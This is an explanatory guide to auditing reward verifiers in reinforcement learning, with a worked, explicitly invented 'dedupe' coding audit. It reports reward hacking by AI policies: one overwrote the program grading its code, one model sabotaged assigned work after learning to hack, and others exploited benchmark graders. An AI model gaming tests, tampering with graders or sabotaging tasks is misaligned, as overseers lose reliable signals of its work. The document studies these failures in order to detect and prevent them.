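Verifier errors can also change how a policy behaves on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Cai and colleagues' experiments with noisy mathematics rewards, a small Llama model's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Someone who tested only the model's mathematics would have missed most of the decline.

Hacking can also disappear and return during training, so a period without it early on is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. In work by Wu and Tang, also covered in the survey, a policy could overwrite the program that graded its code. Its first attempts failed and it went back to solving the tasks, but later attempts succeeded. One model ended up hacking 99.9 percent of the time and solving 1.2 percent of the problems. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

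The most serious concern is that learning to cheat on tests makes a model less trustworthy in general. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in hackable coding environments. After learning to hack them, the model also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests, and even sabotaged work it had been asked to do. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable greatly reduced this effect, although the model still hacked. This suggests that the harm came less from the undeserved reward than from the model learning to do something it took to be forbidden.

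If that is right, two verifiers with the same false-positive rate could have very different effects. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts rather than cheating. A policy rewarded for mistakes like these may learn nothing worse than the mistakes themselves, but Zhang's experiment didn't test this.

Hacking rates for finished models don't show what training does with verifier errors, because a policy in training gets millions of attempts and a reward each time one works. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark by Thaman in which 13 frontier models exploited the graders of tool-use tasks between 0 and 22.3 percent of the time. Strengthening the environments cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing task success. A model's rate therefore depends partly on the opportunities it gets, and a rate of zero shows only that this model didn't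 exploit those graders.

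## How to carry out an audit

A verifier can have a flaw that one policy never exploits and the next one does, so an auditor has to look for flaws directly. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the object scored, the evidence and the claim.
2. Score responses that do no work.
3. Change correct responses in ways that should and should not alter the verdict.
4. Search for wrong responses that pass.
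5. Confirm each one with an oracle.
6. Repair the verifier and test it again.

The example coding task below and all its counts are invented, but the programs behave as described.

### Compare the evidence with the claim

The invented task asks for a Python function called `dedupe`. It takes a list of whole numbers and returns a new list without the repeats. The numbers must stay in the order in which they first appeared, and the original list must not change. For [3, 1, 3], the function should return [3, 1]. This program is correct:

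```
def dedupe(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The verifier takes the last block of code in the response and runs three tests on it. It gives a reward of 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

```
assert dedupe([]) == []
assert dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
assert dedupe([3, 3, 5]) == [3, 5]
```

The object scored is what the function in the last code block returns for three lists. The evidence is the three expected outputs, and the claim is that the program follows the instructions for every list of whole numbers.

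Reading these side by side exposes some gaps. In every test the numbers are in ascending order, so repeats are always next to each other, and no test checks the original list afterwards. This step takes a few minutes, but it can't show whether the policy ever writes a program that is wrong in a way the tests miss.

### Score responses whose correctness is already known

The auditor next scores an empty response, a function that always returns an empty list, and a function that returns its input unchanged. Both functions pass only the first test, so they earn nothing. If the developer had given credit for each test passed, each function would have earned a third of the reward. The empty response contains no code, so the verifier crashes, and the auditor records a missing verdict.

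These checks take seconds and catch only very lenient verifiers, but some, such as the one for τ²-bench's airline tasks, are that lenient.

The auditor then edits the correct program. Some edits keep it correct, like Xin's rewrites of reference answers, and others break it.

| Edit | Should it pass? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `result` | Yes | Pass |
| Add a second code block with an example of use | Yes | Fail |
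| Compare each number only with the last one kept | No | Pass |
| Return the numbers in ascending order | No | Pass |
| Empty the original list before returning | No | Pass |

The second edit reveals a false negative, because the verifier runs only the example and never receives the function. The last three edits reveal false positives, one for each gap in the tests.

Emptying the original list is an unrequested change in otherwise correct work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that the verifiers of two agent benchmarks were worst at catching such changes. Abrich edited correct runs by hand. None of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work led to a confirmed false positive. But in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, an agent could send a coworker the same payment request twice and still pass. In WorkArena, which uses office software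 in a browser, a verifier that checked once after submission passed all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra form field.

Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast may partly reflect where Abrich looked. The method also needs a correct solution to start from, a way to reset the environment, and a verifier that gives the same verdict every time.

### Search for wrong responses that pass

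Hand-written edits cover only the errors that the auditor has thought of. A fuzzer can generate more edits, and a language model can try to write wrong programs that pass. Both methods can find wrong programs that the verifier accepts, but the auditor needs rollouts from the policy to measure how often it produces such programs.

Suppose the auditor samples 200 rollouts for the `dedupe` prompt and an oracle labels them all:

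| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Failed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The verifier accepted 24 of the 54 wrong programs, a false-positive rate of 44 percent, and rejected 10 of the 146 correct ones, a false-negative rate of 7 percent. Wrong programs received 15 percent of the rewards.

Of the 24 wrong programs that passed, 22 use `list(set(items))`. A Python set removes repeats but isn't guaranteed to keep the order, and it usually returns small whole numbers in ascending order. Using a set is therefore a trigger, and it appears in 11 percent of rollouts, often enough for training to reinforce it.

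A real dataset may have thousands of prompts, too many to examine this closely. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's MBPP experiment, an audit of 16 samples per task predicted which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

### Confirm each error with an oracle

The oracle for the invented task runs each program and the reference on 10,000 random lists, much as Rajan compared patches. The lists contain numbers from 0 to 9, because few would contain a repeat if the numbers ran to a million. The oracle compares the returned lists, then checks that the original list is unchanged. A person reads every difference it finds.

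At first the oracle flagged 26 of the passing programs. Two of them differed from the reference only on a nested list that an engineer had added by hand. Those two differences are harmless because the task allows only whole numbers.

Skipping this step can inflate a count. When Abrich repeated the last action of a correct AppWorld run, 39 of the 48 edited runs passed, but an independent check of the stored data confirmed an extra record in only six of them. The check found no extra record in the other 33, but it didn't compare values, so Abrich classed them as unconfirmed rather than harmless. Abrich also kept a separate class for runs that broke down or produced no usable evidence, which included 48 of the 84 planned comparisons in WorkArena. An auditor who dropped these without reporting them would make the evidence look more complete than it is.

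An oracle can't expose an error that it shares with the verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues removed one access rule from their exact verifier and found that 10 percent of all decisions changed. An auditor without the full rules could not have noticed the difference. People who agree with each other can also be wrong. In Xin's study of mathematics checkers, two people agreed on all 200 answers that both had labeled. Xin found this agreement surprisingly high and warned that the two may have had similar habits in judging borderline cases.

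### Repair the verifier and test it again

One new test catches every wrong program found so far:

```
x = [3, 1, 3]
assert dedupe(x) == [3, 1]
assert x == [3, 1, 3]
```

The auditor also changes the extraction rule to take the last code block that defines `dedupe`, which fixes the false negatives. All 146 correct rollouts now pass and all 54 wrong ones fail.

This shows only that the repair handles the cases that prompted it. A new search finds a program that contains the condition `if x and x not in result`. Python treats 0 as false, so the program drops every zero, and no test contains a zero. The auditor adds a test on [0, 2, 0] and searches again.

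*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* automates this cycle and requires every repair to pass three checks. A model reviews the change to make sure it doesn't weaken the tests or alter the task, the software replays known good solutions, and another model solves the task from the instructions alone. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, a single repair without these checks cut Claude Opus 5's pass rate on honest attempts from 94 to 83 percent. With the checks, it stayed at 94 percent.

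Repeated rounds of attack and repair also blocked more attacks than a single repair did. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it cheated successfully in 83 percent of attempts after one checked repair, and still did so in 63 percent after repeated rounds. Gupta and Joshi report a similar limit for a model judge that researchers had retrained to reject the strings that fooled it. A new search found other strings that the judge accepted up to 31 percent of the time.

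Abrich fixed this with a test that counts the new records. It rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. It also passed 13 stored agent runs that the original tests had accepted. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music nobody asked for, which neither version of the tests checks for.

Computer time for repairs can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi put the cost of automatically repairing 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks at $3.60. Human labor costs far more. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing SWE-Bench Pro, for example.

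### How many responses to check

Suppose the auditor now samples new programs until the oracle has found 300 wrong ones, and the repaired verifier rejects them all. The false-positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is u, the chance of seeing no false positives among n independent wrong responses is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

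(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, derives the exact upper bound on the false positive rate. For 300 cases with no false positives, the exact bound is 0.99 percent, and the shortcut (3/300) gives 1 percent. One false positive among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

Here n is the number of wrong responses, not the total number of rollouts. In the invented audit, 27 percent of rollouts were wrong, so finding 300 wrong responses takes about 1,100 rollouts.

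On hard prompts, where few rollouts are right, even a false-positive rate of 1 percent can make a large share of the rewards undeserved.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of responses that the auditor sampled from. If a trigger appears in one wrong response in 1,000, a sample of 300 will miss it 74 percent of the time, and training could later make it common. If a model attacks the verifier 300 times and fails each time, that doesn't give a bound on the policy's error rate, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what the policy writes.

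*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The same applies to an audit. If the oracle recognizes only half of the wrong responses that pass, 300 clean cases give an upper bound of about 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Rollouts of the same prompt

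The 300 wrong programs are independent samples of what the policy writes for one prompt, so the bound holds for that prompt, but they are no evidence about other prompts. To describe a whole dataset, an auditor has to sample many prompts, and several rollouts of one prompt then add less information than the same number of rollouts from different prompts.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how much less. Xin sampled eight responses from a small Qwen model for each of 24,998 mathematics prompts. Within a group, the verifier errors had a correlation of 0.53. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for such clusters, where k is the group size and ρ the correlation:

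effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

Eight rollouts therefore count as about 1.7 independent ones. Sampling more rollouts of the same prompt hardly helps, since even 100 would count as only 1.9. To match 300 independent wrong responses with groups of eight, an auditor would need about 1,400 wrong responses from 177 prompts. One wrong response from each of 300 prompts is just as informative and requires far fewer oracle checks.

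The correlation varied with the type of answer. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, so an auditor shouldn't assume 0.53 for another verifier. Xin notes that some of the correlation may come from prompts being easy or hard. This doesn't affect the choice of sample size, because the rollouts are redundant either way. A bigger concern is that Xin calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without human labels, so it may reflect the policy's mistakes as well as the verifier's.

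### Why one audit is not enough

An audit done before training describes only the policy at that point. For one of Egashira and colleagues' models, such an audit would have made the "python" verifier look almost perfect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. That study didn't involve training, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much early audits understate exploitable errors.

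Estimates based on old labels can be inaccurate even when there are many labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a judge whose errors depended on how an agent did its task. Estimates based on 600 earlier labels had an average error of 0.188, and using 4,800 labels reduced it only to 0.077. Labeling a random 12 percent of the current runs reduced it to about 0.02. The paper doesn't report the number of current runs, so it isn't clear which approach needed fewer labels.

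Audits on fresh rollouts can also mislead, because an unchanged verifier can appear to get worse as the policy improves. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers a verifier that scores one part of a task. Developers audit it by comparing its scores with success on the whole task. Once the policy always gets that part right, the scores can't explain why some runs fail.

An auditor should therefore keep a fixed collection of wrong responses as well as sampling new ones. In the invented task, the policy may stop using sets after the repair, and then only the stored programs would test whether the verifier rejects programs that use them. Both stored and new responses are worth scoring at regular checkpoints and whenever the reward suddenly jumps, as it did when a policy learned to fool Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge.

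### Using labels to correct training

An auditor's labels can also change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues explain why training needs these outside labels. They prove three related results, one of which is that you can't tell from training logs whether a verifier accepts wrong responses.

The second result assumes the auditor already knows that some accepted responses are wrong. Even so, the same logs could occur whether a particular response is right or wrong, so any method that uses only the logs must misjudge that response at least half the time in one of the two cases.

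The third result is that no method can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses unless it has information from outside the verifier. If we swapped which accepted responses are right and which are wrong, the logs would look the same, so an algorithm would make the same update. But an update that made errors rarer before the swap would make correct responses rarer after it. This limit also applies to methods that use the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

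Moya and colleagues get that information from an oracle. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so the probability of acceptance has two parts:

P(accepted) = P(correct) + P(wrong but accepted)

The oracle checks some of the accepted responses. The algorithm computes the change to the policy's parameters that would make the wrong ones less likely, removes any part that would affect the total probability of acceptance, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Because the correction doesn't change that total, any reduction in wrong accepted responses comes with an equal increase in correct ones.

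They tested this on a small Qwen model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when the oracle checked every accepted response, and 95.2 percent when it checked a quarter of them.

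This was an easy case for partial checking because copying the hint was a single, obvious kind of error. A few labels were probably enough to point the correction in the right direction, but errors with many unrelated causes may need more. The guarantee also depends on the verifier having no false negatives, and it covers idealized training with exact gradients.

### Which groups to check, and what to do with a caught response

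Moya and colleagues chose at random which responses to check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether a limited number of checks could be more effective if the auditor chose them by group. They also varied the reward a wrong response receives once the oracle has caught it.

The choice of reward matters because GRPO compares each rollout with its group. In their LeetCode experiment, a programming task, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary fail 0.5. Take a group of 16 with four undeserved passes and 12 fails. The experiment used the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the earlier examples, so the advantages are slightly smaller:

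| Reward given to the four | Their advantage |
|---|---|
| 3.5 (nobody checks them) | 1.68 |
| 0.5 (same as a fail) | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 |

Treating a caught response as an ordinary fail makes all 16 rewards equal, so the group provides no learning signal. This group then neither rewards nor discourages cheating, but every group that nobody checked still rewards it. The reward of −2.5 is as far below a fail as a pass is above it. The general formula is 2b − a, where a is the reward for a pass and b is the reward for a fail, and it exactly reverses the update that a pass would have produced.

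Li and colleagues start with the groups that have the fewest passes. If only one of 16 rollouts passes and the pass is undeserved, it has an advantage of 3.75, and an auditor can catch it with one check. If 12 of the 16 pass, each pass has an advantage of only 0.56, and the auditor has to check all 12.

They started from a policy that cheated in about a quarter of its rollouts and trained it for 40 more steps. The table gives the share of cheating rollouts over the last ten steps.

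| Groups checked | Reward if caught | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | None caught | 53% |
| Random order, a third of all passes | −2.5 | 36% to 52% |
| Fewest passes first, a third of all passes | −2.5 | Near zero |
| 8 random groups per step | 0.5 | 42% |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46% |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| Every group | 0.5 | 1% to 21% |

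The auditor needed both to check the best groups and to apply the heavier penalty. Checking the best groups didn't help when a caught response counted as a fail, and the heavier penalty didn't help much when the auditor chose groups at random. With the mild penalty, one of three runs still had 21 percent cheating even when the auditor checked every pass.

Starting with the fewest passes also used about half as many checks as random order, because there were fewer passes to check once cheating had stopped. But checking only a tenth of the passes failed in both runs, with more than 40 percent cheating at the end, while checking a fifth succeeded in both.

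In Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with an editable test, this method used 28 percent of the labels of a full audit and came within about two points of the full audit's accuracy on new problems. Two other methods checked passes or groups at random and scaled up each correction to account for the unchecked ones. They also reduced cheating, but accuracy ended 6 to 12 points lower, apparently because individual updates were so noisy.

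The experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and began after cheating had become common. The oracle also needed few resources to run and was close to perfect. With a less reliable oracle, correct responses would sometimes receive the heavy penalty, and the policy could learn to exploit whatever the oracle missed.

An auditor shouldn't use the labels from this method to estimate how common errors are. Early in training, 55 to 63 percent of checks on low-pass groups found a cheating response, compared with 44 to 46 percent of checks on random groups. To measure the error rate, the auditor needs a separate random sample, preferably labeled by an oracle that isn't used in training.

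### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what every study of verifiable rewards should report. They support each item with findings from the literature, but they haven't tested whether using the list improves verifiers. They also don't estimate the effort each item takes, though readers can roughly judge this from what the item requires.

| Report | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
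| The verifier's name, version, extraction settings and coverage, and the separate grader used for evaluation | Minutes, if the software logs its settings | Whether the verdicts are right |
| False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training; attacks on any model judge | Hundreds of oracle checks each time | Very rare triggers, or errors that the oracle shares |
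| An oracle's reward beside the training reward, for the best and final checkpoints and several runs | Oracle checks throughout training, plus the repeat runs | Which flaw caused a gap between the two |
| Results for more than one model family, with random and format-only rewards for comparison, on benchmarks newer than the model | Six training runs for two families and three rewards, before any repeats | How another family would respond |
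| For rewards without a reference, their accuracy against known correct answers | Correct answers for a sample of prompts | Accuracy on prompts that nobody can answer |
| Checked references, imitation data filtered by the intended standard, and published verdicts and code | Expert time, mostly for the references | Errors that the experts missed |

Testing several model families is expensive, but it's needed because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

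The item on rewards without a reference applies, for example, when the policy's most common answer is treated as correct. In one such study, only 37 percent of these answers were right at the start, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong responses didn't match the wrong majority answer and so earned nothing. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

### A compact audit record

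A developer who only needs to decide whether to train on a verifier can use a shorter record, with one row for each of the four questions. For the repaired `dedupe` verifier, it would look like this:

| Question | Entry | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What object does the verifier score? | The list returned by the last code block that defines `dedupe`, and in one test the original list | Ten minutes of reading | Whether the explanation around the code is right |
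| What evidence does it use? | Expected outputs for five lists | Two rounds of search and repair | How the program handles any other list |
| What else moves the reward? | Nothing found among the edits tried; a response without code gets no verdict | An hour to write the edits | The effect of changes that nobody tried |
| What claim can a pass support? | The program is probably correct: the verifier accepted none of 300 wrong programs, so its false-positive rate is below about 1% for this prompt and this policy | About 1,100 oracle checks | Error rates for other prompts or a later policy |

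The first three rows stay valid until someone changes the verifier, but the auditor has to update the last row at every checkpoint because the policy will have changed.
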